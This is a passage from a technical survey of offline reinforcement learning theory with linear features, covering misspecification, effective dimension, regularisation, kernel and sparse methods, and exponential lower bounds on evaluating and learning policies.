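The gap Δ is a property of Q*, so an analyst cannot read it directly from the data, which makes these rates hard to turn into error bars. If Δ is small, the bound of order 1/(ΔK) is worse than the usual bound of order 1/√K until K is of order 1/Δ².

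### Robustness to a changed environment

The environment in which someone uses a policy may differ from the one that produced the data. Distributionally robust methods therefore maximise the worst-case value over all transition probabilities within some distance of the original ones. In the usual linear version, the features are non-negative and sum to 1, and each of the d factors μ_h has its own set of possible changes. The worst case for each factor then requires its own regression target, so the d weights come from different regressions and their errors cannot cancel. The elliptical norm gives way to a sum over the coordinates,

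Σ_j φ_j·√((Λ_h⁻¹)_{jj}),

which is at least ‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} by the triangle inequality. With evenly spread data, Λ_h ≈ (K/d)·I, and a feature vector with all entries equal to 1/d, the elliptical norm is 1/√K and the sum is √(d/K). The robust guarantee can therefore cost another factor of √d. For one-hot features the two expressions are equal.

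## Choosing the number of features and the regularisation strength

The theorems so far assume that the linear form is exact, which is rarely true for features designed by hand or taken from a neural network. The natural remedy is to add features, which brings the best linear fit closer to the truth but also enlarges the confidence radius and the elliptical norms. The regularisation strength λ involves a similar trade-off, because a larger λ reduces the noise in the estimate but shrinks it further towards zero.

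### The cost of an imperfect fit

Suppose that for the best weight vector w, the mean response at every state-action pair is within ε of φᵀw. This ε is the misspecification. Sample i then contributes a deviation b_i with |b_i| ≤ ε, and the regression error gains the term Λ⁻¹Σ_i φ_i b_i. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues prove that ‖Σ_i φ_i b_i‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ ε√K. (The squared norm is bᵀΦΛ⁻¹Φᵀb, where the rows of Φ are the recorded vectors, and no eigenvalue of ΦΛ⁻¹Φᵀ exceeds 1.) The error of one prediction is therefore at most

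(β + ε√K)·‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} + ε.

The bound's ε term is ε√K times the elliptical norm. At a typical recorded point the norm is about √(d/K), so the term is about ε√d, and more data does not reduce it. Where the data gives no information, the norm stays near 1/√λ, so the multiplier on ε grows like √K. Someone who can choose which points to record can keep the multiplier near √d everywhere.

Over a whole episode, PEVI needs a penalty that includes the extra terms. Its bound then grows, up to a constant factor, by

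2Hε·(√(dC) + 1),

because H regressions each contribute ε times the expected norm, and C is the best policy's relative condition number. The actor-critic method PACLE pays less. The theorem of Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill uses the norm of the mean feature, which is at most √(C/K), so its misspecification terms add up to about Hε·(2√C + 1). For d = 100, H = 10, C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 3.0 for PEVI and 0.38 for PACLE, where values range from 0 to 10.

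Adding features reduces the approximation error ε but increases the estimation error. For example, suppose a one-step problem has K = 10⁶ samples and noise of size 1, and the best fit with d features has ε = 1/d. Ignoring logarithms, the estimation error at a typical point is √d·√(d/K) = d/√K.

| Features d | Estimation d/√K | Misspecification ε√d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.326 |
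| 30 | 0.030 | 0.183 | 0.213 |
| 60 | 0.060 | 0.129 | 0.189 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 300 | 0.300 | 0.058 | 0.358 |

The best choice is about d = 63 features. But if the misspecification error ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the misspecification term grows with d, and every added feature makes the bound worse. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) calls this paradoxical, since a richer model can then perform worse even with unlimited data.

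With several steps, adding features can also increase ε, because the backups of a larger class of functions must then be nearly linear. In the line example from the first section, using separate features for left and right at the second step breaks Bellman completeness and raises ε from 0 to 1.

### How small the multiplier can be

Some of this amplification is due to least squares. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) gives a construction with two candidate functions. The first is wrong by ε everywhere. The second is exact on 99% of the data and wrong by slightly less than 10ε on the remaining 1%. The second has slightly lower mean squared error, so least squares picks it even with infinite data. If the target policy spends all its time in that 1%, the error is almost 10ε, whereas the first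 function's error would be ε. In general, the error is multiplied by √R, where R is the largest density ratio between the target policy's distribution and the data distribution.

An alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares each pair of candidates only on the samples where they differ by at least 3ε, and returns the function with the best worst-case comparison. In the example, only the 1% region remains, and the first function fits better there. With unlimited data, the squared error under the target distribution is at most 17ε², whatever R is. For offline policy learning with discount factor γ, this reduces the misspecification term from order ε√R/(1−γ) to ε/(1−γ), where R now covers all policies in the class. The method does not appear computationally tractable, because the filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex.

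The improvement depends on bounded density ratios. If only the relative condition number is bounded, earlier lower bounds show that an error of order ε√C is unavoidable. Under misspecification, bounding the density ratios therefore allows a stronger guarantee, even though this assumption was described as needlessly strict for linear features in the section on coverage.

In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) studied how much worse than the best linear function a policy's value estimate must be with unlimited data. Their estimator, LSTD, is the infinite-horizon version of fitted Q-evaluation. Let A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ], where φ′ is the next feature vector. The table gives the smallest possible multiplier on the best linear function's error, where error means the largest error over all states.

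| Data | Smallest multiplier |
|---|---|
| Some states may be missing | about 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A) |
| All states occur, but the learner sees only their features | 2/(1−γ) |
| All states occur and the learner sees them | 1 |

σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A. The first row gives an upper bound for LSTD. A lower bound matches it up to a factor of 2 when γ exceeds a constant that is at most 0.7 and σ_min(A) ≤ 1−γ. The earlier example in which the feature doubles shows why A matters. Each recorded feature is ½ and the next one is 1, so the Bellman equation is ½w = r + γw and A = ½(½ − γ). At γ = ½ and r = 0, every w solves the equation, so the data cannot determine the value. At γ = 0.45, the bound on the multiplier is 59.

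The estimator that attains the multiplier 2/(1−γ) treats each distinct feature vector as a separate state, so the data it needs grows with the number of distinct vectors. The multiplier is 200 at γ = 0.99, and it still grows linearly with the horizon, since 1/(1−γ) corresponds to H. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) also obtains a loss that is linear in H, for a different problem where only Q* is nearly linear and few of its weights are nonzero. It gives an algorithm with a loss of order Hε and a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors.

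For policy learning, the guarantee also depends on which backup operator maps linear functions to nearly linear ones. If it is the optimality operator T_h, and the data covers only the comparator policy, the guarantee of Golowich and Moitra scales with √ε instead of ε. No algorithm can improve on this scaling, even with d = H = 2 and four actions.

The paper's lower bound starts from the two-action example in the section on coverage, where the data determines only the second weight, and changes the features slightly. A greedy policy chooses the action with the slightly larger second entry, and a change of size ε in the features can reverse that choice. Because the first weight is unknown, the reversal can cause a loss of about 1. Choosing at random avoids this loss but causes some loss in other versions of the problem. The paper's algorithm balances the two losses by adding Gaussian noise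 of size about √ε to the weights of its policies. The comparison policy in the construction is not optimal, and it is an open question whether a loss linear in ε is possible when the comparison policy is optimal.

### Effective dimension and information gain

The count d overstates the estimation error when the data varies mainly along a few directions. Let σ_1, …, σ_d be the eigenvalues of Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ, the data covariance without λI. (σ without an index is still the noise level.) The effective dimension is

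d_eff = Σ_i σ_i/(σ_i + λ).

An eigenvalue adds almost one to d_eff if it is far above λ and almost zero if it is far below. The sum of these contributions, d_eff, equals the trace in the first section, so the squared elliptical norm averages exactly d_eff/K over the recorded vectors.

The information gain is

g = ½·log(det Λ/λ^d) = ½·Σ_i log(1 + σ_i/λ).

The log-determinant in the self-normalised inequality equals 2g, so the radius β is σ√(2g + 2·log(1/δ)) + √λ‖w‖. The effective dimension d_eff and 2g differ by at most a logarithmic factor, since d_eff ≤ 2g ≤ d_eff·(1 + log(1 + K/λ)).

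The next table compares three datasets, each with d = 1,000 features and K = 10,000 samples, for σ = ½, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The width is the noise part of β (without the λ term) times the typical norm √(d_eff/K).

| Eigenvalues σ_i | d_eff | 2g | Noise part of β | Typical norm | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 10 | 909 | 2,398 | 24.5 | 0.30 | 7.4 |
| 6,000/i² | 115 | 231 | 7.7 | 0.107 | 0.83 |
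| 10,000/2ⁱ | 12.8 | 59 | 4.0 | 0.036 | 0.14 |

For rewards between 0 and 1 and the same d, the bound is uninformative when the data is spread evenly across directions and informative when each eigenvalue is half the previous one. The width is small only for points that resemble the data, because a feature vector along a direction with a small eigenvalue still has a norm close to 1.

### What λ does

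The regularisation strength λ keeps the error bound finite in directions that never occur in the data, where the elliptical norm is exactly ‖φ‖/√λ. It also keeps Λ invertible when d exceeds K, but it adds the shrinkage term √λ‖w‖ to β.

A linear MDP guarantees only ‖w‖ ≤ H√d, so the shrinkage term can be as large as √λ·H√d. The usual choices of λ keep this term no larger than the noise part of the radius:

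- With a noise part of order H√d or more, as in PEVI, λ = 1 is small enough.
- Variance weighting reduces the noise part to order √d, which calls for λ = 1/H².
- For a finite list of M feature vectors, the noise part is of order H√(log M), and λ = 1/d reduces the shrinkage term to H.

These choices preserve the rate but may not give the narrowest bound. The next table uses the dataset with eigenvalues 6,000/i² and assumes ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

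| λ | d_eff | Noise part of β | √λ‖w‖ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 37 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 22 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 12 | 2.6 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 32 | 0.61 |

Here the width at λ = 30 is less than half the width at λ = 1. If the weights have the worst-case norm for a linear MDP, the best λ is much smaller. For the eigenvalues 10,000/2ⁱ and noise with a range of H, noise contributes about 4H to the radius at λ = 1 and shrinkage contributes about 32H. At λ = 1/d they contribute about 7H and H, and the width falls from 1.3H to 0.37H. A small effective dimension therefore helps little unless the weights have a small norm or λ is also small.

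The self-normalised inequality holds for a λ fixed in advance. With a fixed design, λ may also depend on the recorded features, but not on the rewards. An analyst can choose among m values of λ after seeing the results by replacing δ with δ/m.

### Pessimistic value iteration with kernels

Since the bounds depend on g and ‖w‖, the number of features can be infinite. A kernel k(z,z′) = φ(z)ᵀφ(z′) gives the inner product of two feature vectors directly, where z is a state-action pair. Let G be the matrix of kernel values between the n recorded pairs and k(z) the vector of kernel values between z and those pairs. The ridge prediction is k(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y, and

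‖φ(z)‖²_{Λ⁻¹} = ( k(z,z) − k(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹k(z) )/λ.

Neither formula contains the feature vectors themselves, and the computation uses an n×n matrix instead of a d×d matrix.

Jin, Yang and Wang run PEVI with these formulas, using a separate group of n = K/H episodes for each step. They assume that the backup of every function with values in [0,H] has weights of norm at most R_Q·H. The radius is then

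β = H·√( 2λR_Q² + 2g_max + 4·log(H/δ) + 2/H ),

where g_max is the largest information gain that any n pairs could produce, and λ ≥ 1 + 1/K. The guarantee has the same form as for linear features, with this β and a constant of 2√2 instead of 2. With d features, g_max is of order d·log K and β is of order H√d, as for linear PEVI with data splitting.

If the kernel's eigenvalues decay exponentially, β is H times a power of a logarithm, with no dimension factor. If the j-th eigenvalue decays like j^{−p}, β grows as a power of K. For two-dimensional state-action pairs, p = 10, bounded eigenfunctions and good coverage, the paper's corollary gives a rate of about K^{−0.26}. Halving the error then takes about 14 times as much data, compared with 4 times at a rate of K^{−1/2}.

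Kernels also change the multiplier on ε. For independent samples in a one-step problem, Maran and Szepesvári show that this multiplier is the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which the ridge operator can magnify a bounded function. It is at most √d_eff if the eigenfunctions are bounded by one, and for some kernels it is much smaller because errors in different places do not accumulate. For example, it is of order log(n/λ) for a periodic kernel in one dimension whose eigenvalues decrease with frequency. With eigenvalues 1/(1+i²), a million samples and λ = 1, √d_eff is about 40 and log(n/λ) is about 14, ignoring constant factors.

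### Sparse models and more features than samples

When only s of the d features matter but nobody knows which, the Lasso can look for them. It replaces the ridge penalty with a multiple of Σ_j|w_j|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient*, use it in fitted Q-evaluation for linear MDPs whose transitions depend on s features. Their error bound for N transitions is of order

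(s/C_min)·√( log(d/δ)/(N(1−γ)⁵) ).

C_min is a restricted smallest eigenvalue of Σ_b, a minimum over weight vectors concentrated on at most s entries. The Lasso bound depends on d only through a logarithm, but it grows linearly in s rather than as √s. For the method without sparsity, the paper gives √(d/(C_min·N(1−γ)⁴)), where C_min is the ordinary smallest eigenvalue. With d = 1,000, s = 10, δ = 0.05 and C_min = 1 in both bounds, the factors s√(log(d/δ)) and √d are both about 32, so the Lasso bound is better only for larger d or smaller s.

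These results allow every entry of φ to be as large as 1, so φ can have length √d. If instead ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, then C_min, like κ, is at most 1/d, and the bounds depend on d again. Sparsity helps when many features are active at once but few of them matter.

For policy learning, the upper bound is again proportional to s/C_min, while the lower bound is proportional to √(s/C_min). Hao and colleagues also propose selecting features first, then running ordinary fitted Q-evaluation on them. The error depends on the divergence χ² restricted to the selected features, with no separate factor of s. The proof requires every relevant feature to have a clear effect on the next features. For d = 1,000, s = 10, δ = 0.05 and C_min = 1, the required root-mean-square effect falls below 1 only with more than 29 million transitions. On the Mountain Car control problem with 800 features, the Lasso version had a clearly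 smaller error than the standard method.

*Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) selects features by Lasso regression on the immediate rewards alone, so errors in the value estimates do not affect the selection. It then fits the Q-function on the selected features. The method relies on structural assumptions, without which it would drop features that predict only future rewards.

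Pessimism is harder to combine with sparsity. With d = 1,000 and K = 100, at least 900 directions are absent from the data, so for λ = 1 a unit vector in a random direction has a squared elliptical norm of at least 0.9 on average. PEVI would penalise nearly every action by almost the full β, mostly for features that do not matter. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, identify this penalty on each action as the obstacle and use an actor-critic method instead. They need coverage of only one good policy, measured by the relative condition number C over weight vectors with at most 2s nonzero entries. The loss is of order

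H²·√(Cs)/N^{1/4},

where N is here the number of episodes, and the dimension enters only through logarithms. The slow rate comes from sparse regression without full coverage, where the squared prediction error shrinks only as 1/√N. For H = 10, s = 10 and C = 1, the bound falls below the largest possible value only after a million episodes, before constants. In the regime d > N, the theorem therefore gives useful numbers only for very large feature sets.

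### Learned features

All these bounds treat φ as fixed before the regression. If a neural network learned φ from the same rewards, the noise is not independent of the features and the radius β is not valid. An analyst can instead learn φ on half of the episodes and run the regressions on the other half, which widens the bounds by a factor of about √2. Choosing among m feature maps fixed in advance widens them less. Replacing δ with δ/m accounts for the choice and adds 2·log m to the squared noise part of β/σ. For 20 candidates this adds about 6, while the squared noise part is 237 for the dataset with eigenvalues 6,000/i². Neither method reduces ε, which depends on how well the chosen features fit.

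Practical methods often fall outside the theorems for sparse linear models. *Sparse-Reg* (2025) prunes neural networks for offline reinforcement learning once, at initialisation, and cites earlier work in which networks lost no efficiency with up to 95% of their weights removed. Training still changes the features of the pruned network, so the theorems do not apply to it.

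## Checking whether linear value functions are enough

Almost every polynomial rate so far assumes Bellman completeness or a linear MDP. People who choose linear features usually assume only that the Q-function is linear, which is a weaker condition. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that the number of samples needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear and the data covers all feature directions evenly. Their example has two actions and only H(d/2 + 1) states, which is 60 for d = H = 10.

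### The hard instance

Each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one unseen state, which never appears in the data. In ordinary state c, action a₁ leads to the next step's unseen state and a₂ leads to the next step's ordinary state c. In the unseen state, both actions lead to the next step's unseen state. The episode starts in the unseen state, so it stays there under every policy.

The features of the ordinary states are one-hot: e_c for action a₁ in state c, and e_{m+c} for action a₂. In the unseen state both actions have the feature

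u = (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m.

This vector is √m times the average of e₁, …, e_m, so its length is 1. If action a₁ is worth v in every ordinary state, a linear Q-function must therefore assign √m·v to the unseen state.

Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, where they pay +1 or −1 with mean r₀. The unseen state pays √m·r₀ at the last step and (√m − 1)·m^{(H−h)/2}·r₀ at an earlier step h. Working backwards gives these values:

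| Step | Action a₁ in an ordinary state | Unseen state |
|---|---|---|
| H | r₀ | √m·r₀ |
| H−1 | √m·r₀ | m·r₀ |
| h | m^{(H−h)/2}·r₀ | m^{(H−h+1)/2}·r₀ |
| 1 | m^{(H−1)/2}·r₀ | m^{H/2}·r₀ |

The unseen state has √m times the value of an ordinary state at every step, as linearity requires. The value of a₂ depends on the policy, but each state-action pair with a₂ has its own weight, which can take any value. So every policy has a linear Q-function.

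Completeness fails. Suppose an algorithm estimates the next unseen state's value as x. The backup then assigns x to a₁ in every ordinary state, so a linear function that matches it there must assign √m·x to the unseen state. The actual backup at the unseen state is the reward plus x. These are equal only if the reward is (√m − 1)·x, and Wang and colleagues chose the rewards so that this holds only when x is the true value.

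The data at each step is spread evenly over the d ordinary state-action pairs, so Σ_b = I/d and κ = 1/d, the largest value κ can have.

Now compare two versions of the process. If r₀ = 0, every policy is worth 0. If r₀ = m^{−H/2}, every policy is worth 1. The datasets differ only in the rewards of the last step, which are coin flips with mean 0 in one version and m^{−H/2} in the other. Telling the coins apart takes a number of flips of order 1/r₀², which is

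(d/2)^H.

For d = H = 10, this is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, because the means differ by only 0.00032. An analyst would need about 64 million samples of the last step to be right 90% of the time in both versions.

The same instance also makes policy learning hard if we add a first decision between taking a fixed reward of ½ and entering the instance. A learner that chooses wrongly loses ½, and choosing correctly requires knowing which version of the instance is the true one.

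The rewards here lie in [−1,1], and this range affects the exponent in the number of samples needed. If rewards were in [0,1] with a mean near zero, a single reward of 1 would rule out r₀ = 0, so about (d/2)^{H/2} samples would be enough, or 3,125 in the example. A variant with a single action restores the exponent to H for rewards in [0,1]. It adds a constant feature and a mirror image of every state, with negated features and rewards, then shifts and halves all rewards. Its κ is a little over half the largest possible value.

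### Why one step is easy

With H = 1, the same features and data are enough. Each of the d pairs has N/d samples, so ordinary regression estimates each weight with an error of about √(d/N). These errors are independent. The prediction for u adds m of them and divides by √m, and since a sum of m independent errors is typically √m times as large as one of them, the result is again about √(d/N). With d = 10 and 1,000 samples the error is 0.1. (A footnote in the paper gives the squared error of the whole weight vector as order d/N. With κ = 1/d it is d²/N, which is still polynomial.)

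With more steps, the errors stop being independent. At step H−1, action a₁ leads from every ordinary state to the same unseen state, so all m regression responses contain the same error e. Adding m identical errors and dividing by √m gives √m·e. Each earlier step multiplies the error by √m again. Without a ridge term and with N transitions per step, the standard error of fitted Q-evaluation at the start is exactly

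m^{(H−1)/2}·√(d/N) = √(2·(d/2)^H / N).

The estimate is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with H. No other method can do much better, since even knowing that all d pairs have the same mean would gain only a factor of √2. For d = H = 10 and a million transitions per step, the standard error is 4.4, although the true value is 0 or 1. An analyst who assumed completeness would use the rate H²√((1 + χ²_𝒬)/K), with 1 + χ²_𝒬 = d, and report an error of about 0.32.

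The growth is visible in the data. The algorithm's estimate ν̂_h of the target policy's mean feature vector is m^{(h−1)/2}·u, whose length reaches 1,398 at step 10, although a true mean feature vector can never be longer than 1.

In the main instance, no policy could have produced the data, because every episode stays in the unseen state. Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the data comes from one behaviour policy, again with κ = 1/d. This example assumes a linear Q-function only for the target policy. The hardness result cannot hold for every policy, because the behaviour policy can be evaluated by averaging the recorded returns. In the proof, evaluating the target policy requires (d/2 − 1)^{H−2} samples, or 65,536 for d = H = 10, though the theorem states the weaker exponent H/2.

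### The product of shift constants

Fitted Q-evaluation has a matching upper bound. Let Σ_b be the data covariance at step h, and let Σ̄_h be the covariance matrix of the features obtained when the target policy chooses an action in each next state recorded at step h−1. For h = 1, the initial state is used instead. The shift constant C_h is the smallest number for which Σ̄_h ⪯ C_h·Σ_b. C_h is based on following the target policy for one step from the recorded states, whereas the relative condition number C is based on the policy's own path.

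Wang and colleagues prove that if the target policy's Q-function is linear, then with probability at least 1 − δ

(v̂ − v)² ≤ c·(C₁·C₂⋯C_H)·dH⁵·√(d·log(dH/δ)/N).

For a policy that takes a₂ in the ordinary states of the hard instance, C₁ = d. Every later C_h is d/2, because half of the recorded transitions lead to the unseen state. The product of these coefficients is 2·(d/2)^H, the same factor as in the exact variance above.

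The rest of the bound is very loose. With d = H = 10 and δ = 0.05, even if the product is 1, the right-hand side falls below 1 only after about 76 trillion transitions per step, ignoring constants. According to the paper, a better dependence on N is possible.

Still, the product shows how little shift is tolerable without completeness. If the behaviour policy is the target policy, every C_h is 1. If every C_h is 1 + 1/H, the product stays below e ≈ 2.72. At H = 10, the product is about 58 if every C_h is 1.5 and 1,024 if every C_h is 2. But a large product does not prove that an estimate is bad, because under completeness the errors do not grow, no matter how large the C_h are.

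### Discounted problems

For infinite-horizon problems with discount factor γ and a linear Q-function for the target policy, *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions for the standard estimators to work. The conditions depend on the matrix M = Σ_b⁻¹E[φφ′ᵀ], which predicts the next features from the current ones. Fitted Q-evaluation repeats its regression many times, and each round multiplies earlier errors by γM. It succeeds if every eigenvalue of γM is below 1 in absolute value, but if one is above 1, the variance grows exponentially with the number of rounds. LSTD solves the Bellman equation directly and needs only that I − γM is invertible.

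In the one-dimensional example with a recorded feature of ½ and a next feature of 1, M = 2. At γ = 0.45, γM is 0.9, and both fitted Q-evaluation and LSTD work. At γ = 0.9, γM is 1.8, so each round of fitted Q-evaluation nearly doubles the error, while LSTD still works because it divides by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is not zero. Suppose the recorded pair gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives −0.25 forever. At γ = 0.9, that state has value −2.5 and the recorded pair has value −1.25. LSTD finds the weight −2.5 exactly, even though the data contain no reward from the second state.

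If I − γM is not invertible, no estimator based only on these averages of features and rewards can recover the value, even from infinite data. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for a broad class of estimators that includes both methods. Their error bound for LSTD has the factor 1/σ_min², where σ_min is the smallest singular value of I − γM after rescaling the features so that Σ_b = I.

Stacking the H regressions of the finite-horizon instance also gives a nearly singular linear system. Its matrix is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so it is always invertible, but its smallest singular value is at most 1/1,398.

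With an infinite horizon, no choice of data can reliably prevent a singular matrix. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) assumes that the recorded state-action pairs are chosen as well as possible without knowing the true process, and that the algorithm sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each pair. Let w be a unit vector that is unknown when the pairs are chosen. If a recorded φ has a component of at most γ in absolute value along w, the next feature vector φ′ can be (φᵀw/γ)·w, whose length is at most 1. The Bellman equation then constrains the weights only along φ − γφ′, which is perpendicular to w, so the recorded pair gives no information about the weight along w.

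To prevent this, the dataset must contain, for every possible w, a feature vector almost parallel to w. At γ = 0.99, almost parallel means within about 8 degrees. For d = 10, Zanette's formula then requires about 170 million different state-action pairs. This number grows roughly as (1/(1−γ))^{(d−1)/2}, which the paper simplifies to (1/(1−γ))^d.

If the data comes from running policies, the evaluation result holds when the target policy has a linear Q-function. If the helper can instead pick state-action pairs directly, the bound holds even when every policy has a linear Q-function. For policy learning from data collected by running policies, the paper assumes a linear Q*, and its bound is smaller by a factor of 2^d, which leaves about 170,000 pairs. An online algorithm solves this policy learning problem with d + 1 policies and one-step episodes, because it can learn w from the observed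 transitions and then try an action in that direction.

This difficulty cannot arise with a finite horizon. With exact feedback, d well-chosen state-action pairs per step are enough to compute all the weights by working backwards from the last step, so the hard instance of Wang and colleagues becomes trivial. That instance is hard because the regressions amplify noise, while in Zanette's examples the equations don't contain enough information.

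### Coverage of every state

In the hard instance, the data covers the features but not the states. Every policy has an infinite density ratio because it spends the whole episode in states missing from the data. The process has only 60 states, and Zanette points out that spreading the data over all of them would make evaluation easy. One might hope that a bounded density ratio for all policies, together with linear Q-functions, would be enough.

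Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is not. In their process, action 1 at the start leads to a state W that pays 3/8 at every later step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of "planted" states. Each planted state moves to X, which pays 1 forever, with probability α, and otherwise to Y, which pays nothing. The remaining, unplanted states cannot be reached from the start. They move to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y, and Z pays α/β, so that planted and unplanted states are worth the same. There are two versions (the numbers leave out factors of γ):

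| | Share of planted states | α | β | Reward of Z | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | ½ | ¼ | ¾ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Version 2 | ¼ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 |

The data includes both planted and unplanted states, but never the reward of Z. In both versions, the next state from a randomly recorded intermediate state is X with probability 1/8, Z with probability 3/8 and Y with probability 1/2. Only intermediate states that occur more than once in the data can help distinguish the two versions. Foster and colleagues prove that with S states every algorithm needs at least on the order of S^{1/3} samples, even though no density ratio exceeds 16.

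Every policy has the same Q-function, which is f₁ in version 1 and f₂ in version 2. It is linear in the features (f₁, f₂), up to scaling, so d = 2. Completeness fails because all intermediate states have the same features, but in version 2 the backup of f₁ is three times as large on planted states as on unplanted ones. On the recorded data, the weights (1,0) and (0,1) both satisfy the Bellman equation on average, so the matrix that LSTD inverts is exactly singular.

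The problem here depends on the data containing unreachable states. Without them, α would be the share of transitions into X. A second theorem gives a lower bound for data from a mixture of policies, in which every recorded state is reachable. The number of samples must then be at least of the order of the smallest of three quantities: S^{1/3}/(log S)², an exponential in the density ratio, and an exponential in 1/(1−γ).

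Realizability is enough under some stronger conditions. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm by Xie and Jiang that needs only a realizable Q*, provided that P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) is bounded for every transition, where μ(s′) is the probability of s′ in the data. They also note that bounded density ratios and realizability suffice when transitions are deterministic. The hard instance of Wang and colleagues has deterministic transitions, so its difficulty depends on states missing from the data.

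### What whole episodes add

Both theorems of Foster and colleagues apply to data made up of separate transitions. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) prove that policy learning is possible with polynomially many samples if the data are complete episodes from one behaviour policy, every policy has a linear Q-function, and all density ratios are at most C₀.

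The method relies on an observation from online learning that an MDP with linear Q-functions can fail to be a linear MDP only in states where the choice of action matters little. For example, suppose that in some state one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives ½ now and ½ at the next step. Both have value 1 under every policy, so they can have the same features, but then no linear function of those features can represent their different rewards.

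The range of a state is the largest difference between the Q-values of two actions there, over all policies. The algorithm skips every state whose range is below a threshold α by following the recorded actions and adding up the rewards until the episode reaches a state where the choice of action matters. With these states skipped, the process is a linear MDP, and completeness holds.

To make the change gradual, each state has a skipping weight between 0 and 1. If the next three states have weights 1, 0.7 and 0, the regression response is

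0.3·(r_h + r_{h+1} + V̂(s_{h+2})) + 0.7·(r_h + r_{h+1} + r_{h+2} + V̂(s_{h+3})).

This requires consecutive rewards and states from the same episode, which a set of unconnected transitions does not contain. Skipping changes the value of a policy by at most Hα. A smaller α allows larger weights in the linear MDP, but the sample size depends only logarithmically on α, so α can be very small.

The algorithm isn't given the states to skip. It describes the range function with about Hd² numbers, up to logarithmic factors, and considers every setting of these numbers that passes a consistency check on the data. For policy learning, it picks the setting with the highest estimated value at the start. This is safe because each setting that passes gives an accurate estimate of some policy's value, so the highest estimate can't be much above the optimal value.

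Evaluation needs a different rule, because the highest value is not the target policy's value. The later paper by Tkachuk and colleagues chooses the setting for which skipping changes the target policy's estimated value least, averaged over the recorded states. Computing this change requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which is why the theorem assumes that they are known. Up to logarithms, the numbers of episodes are

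- C₀³H⁷d³/ε² for learning a policy with loss at most ε, which improves the 2024 result by a factor of C₀d,
- C₀⁵H⁷d³/ε² for evaluating a policy to within ε.

For d = H = 10, C₀ = 2 and ε = 1, the two formulas give 80 billion and 320 billion episodes, before constants. With d = 10 and the same C₀ and ε, the formula for learning falls below (d/2)^H only when H is at least 19. C₀ is at least the number of actions, A, because the behaviour policy takes some action in the first state with probability at most 1/A. Neither paper gives a computationally efficient algorithm, because the set of settings to search is not convex.

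Using data from episodes does not remove the need for every policy's Q-function to be linear. According to Tkachuk and colleagues, Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that evaluation can require a number of episodes exponential in H if only the target policy's Q-function is realizable, even with bounded density ratios.

### When only Q* is realizable

Many practical methods, such as conservative Q-learning, estimate Q* and penalise actions missing from the data. They need no assumption about the Q-functions of other policies, and ideally the data would only need to cover the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that a realizable Q*, coverage of the best policy and Bellman completeness are not enough, even together.

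The process begins with a choice between two actions, one of which has a slightly higher average reward, by Δ. The better action leads to a large group of states B and the other to a large group A, and the learner does not know which state belongs to which group. From B the agent reaches a state where the recorded action z gives a reward of 1, so the learner can copy the data. From A it reaches a state where one of two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1, and the learner has to guess which because the data does not show it. Every state in both groups therefore has optimal value 1, so Q* does not indicate which group to prefer.

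To find the way to B, the learner must detect the reward difference Δ or see the same group state in two kinds of transitions. The lower bound is of order

(1/ε)·min{√S, 1/Δ²}

samples, with a class of only four functions. With whole episodes, the minimum also includes 2^H, and the bound loses a factor polynomial in H.

This is consistent with the positive result of Golowich and Moitra in the section on policy learning, which requires the backup of every linear function to be linear. The four functions here are closed under backups, but their linear combinations are not. For example, averaging two functions that assign reward 1 to different unrecorded actions gives a function whose best value after A is below 1, while its best value after B is still 1.

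Liu and colleagues divide the loss into an estimation error for Q* and a "decision complexity", which measures how much a learner can lose when several candidates for Q* remain. Completeness controls the estimation error, and either a gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for leaving a reference policy controls the decision complexity. With the penalty, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in an earlier analysis. They also prove the first guarantee for conservative Q-learning with function approximation.

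The table compares the results.

| Source | What is linear or realizable | Data | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Q^π for every π | κ = 1/d | at least (d/2)^H |
| Zanette | Q^π for every π | any pairs, exact feedback, discounted | at least about (1/(1−γ))^{(d−1)/2} pairs |
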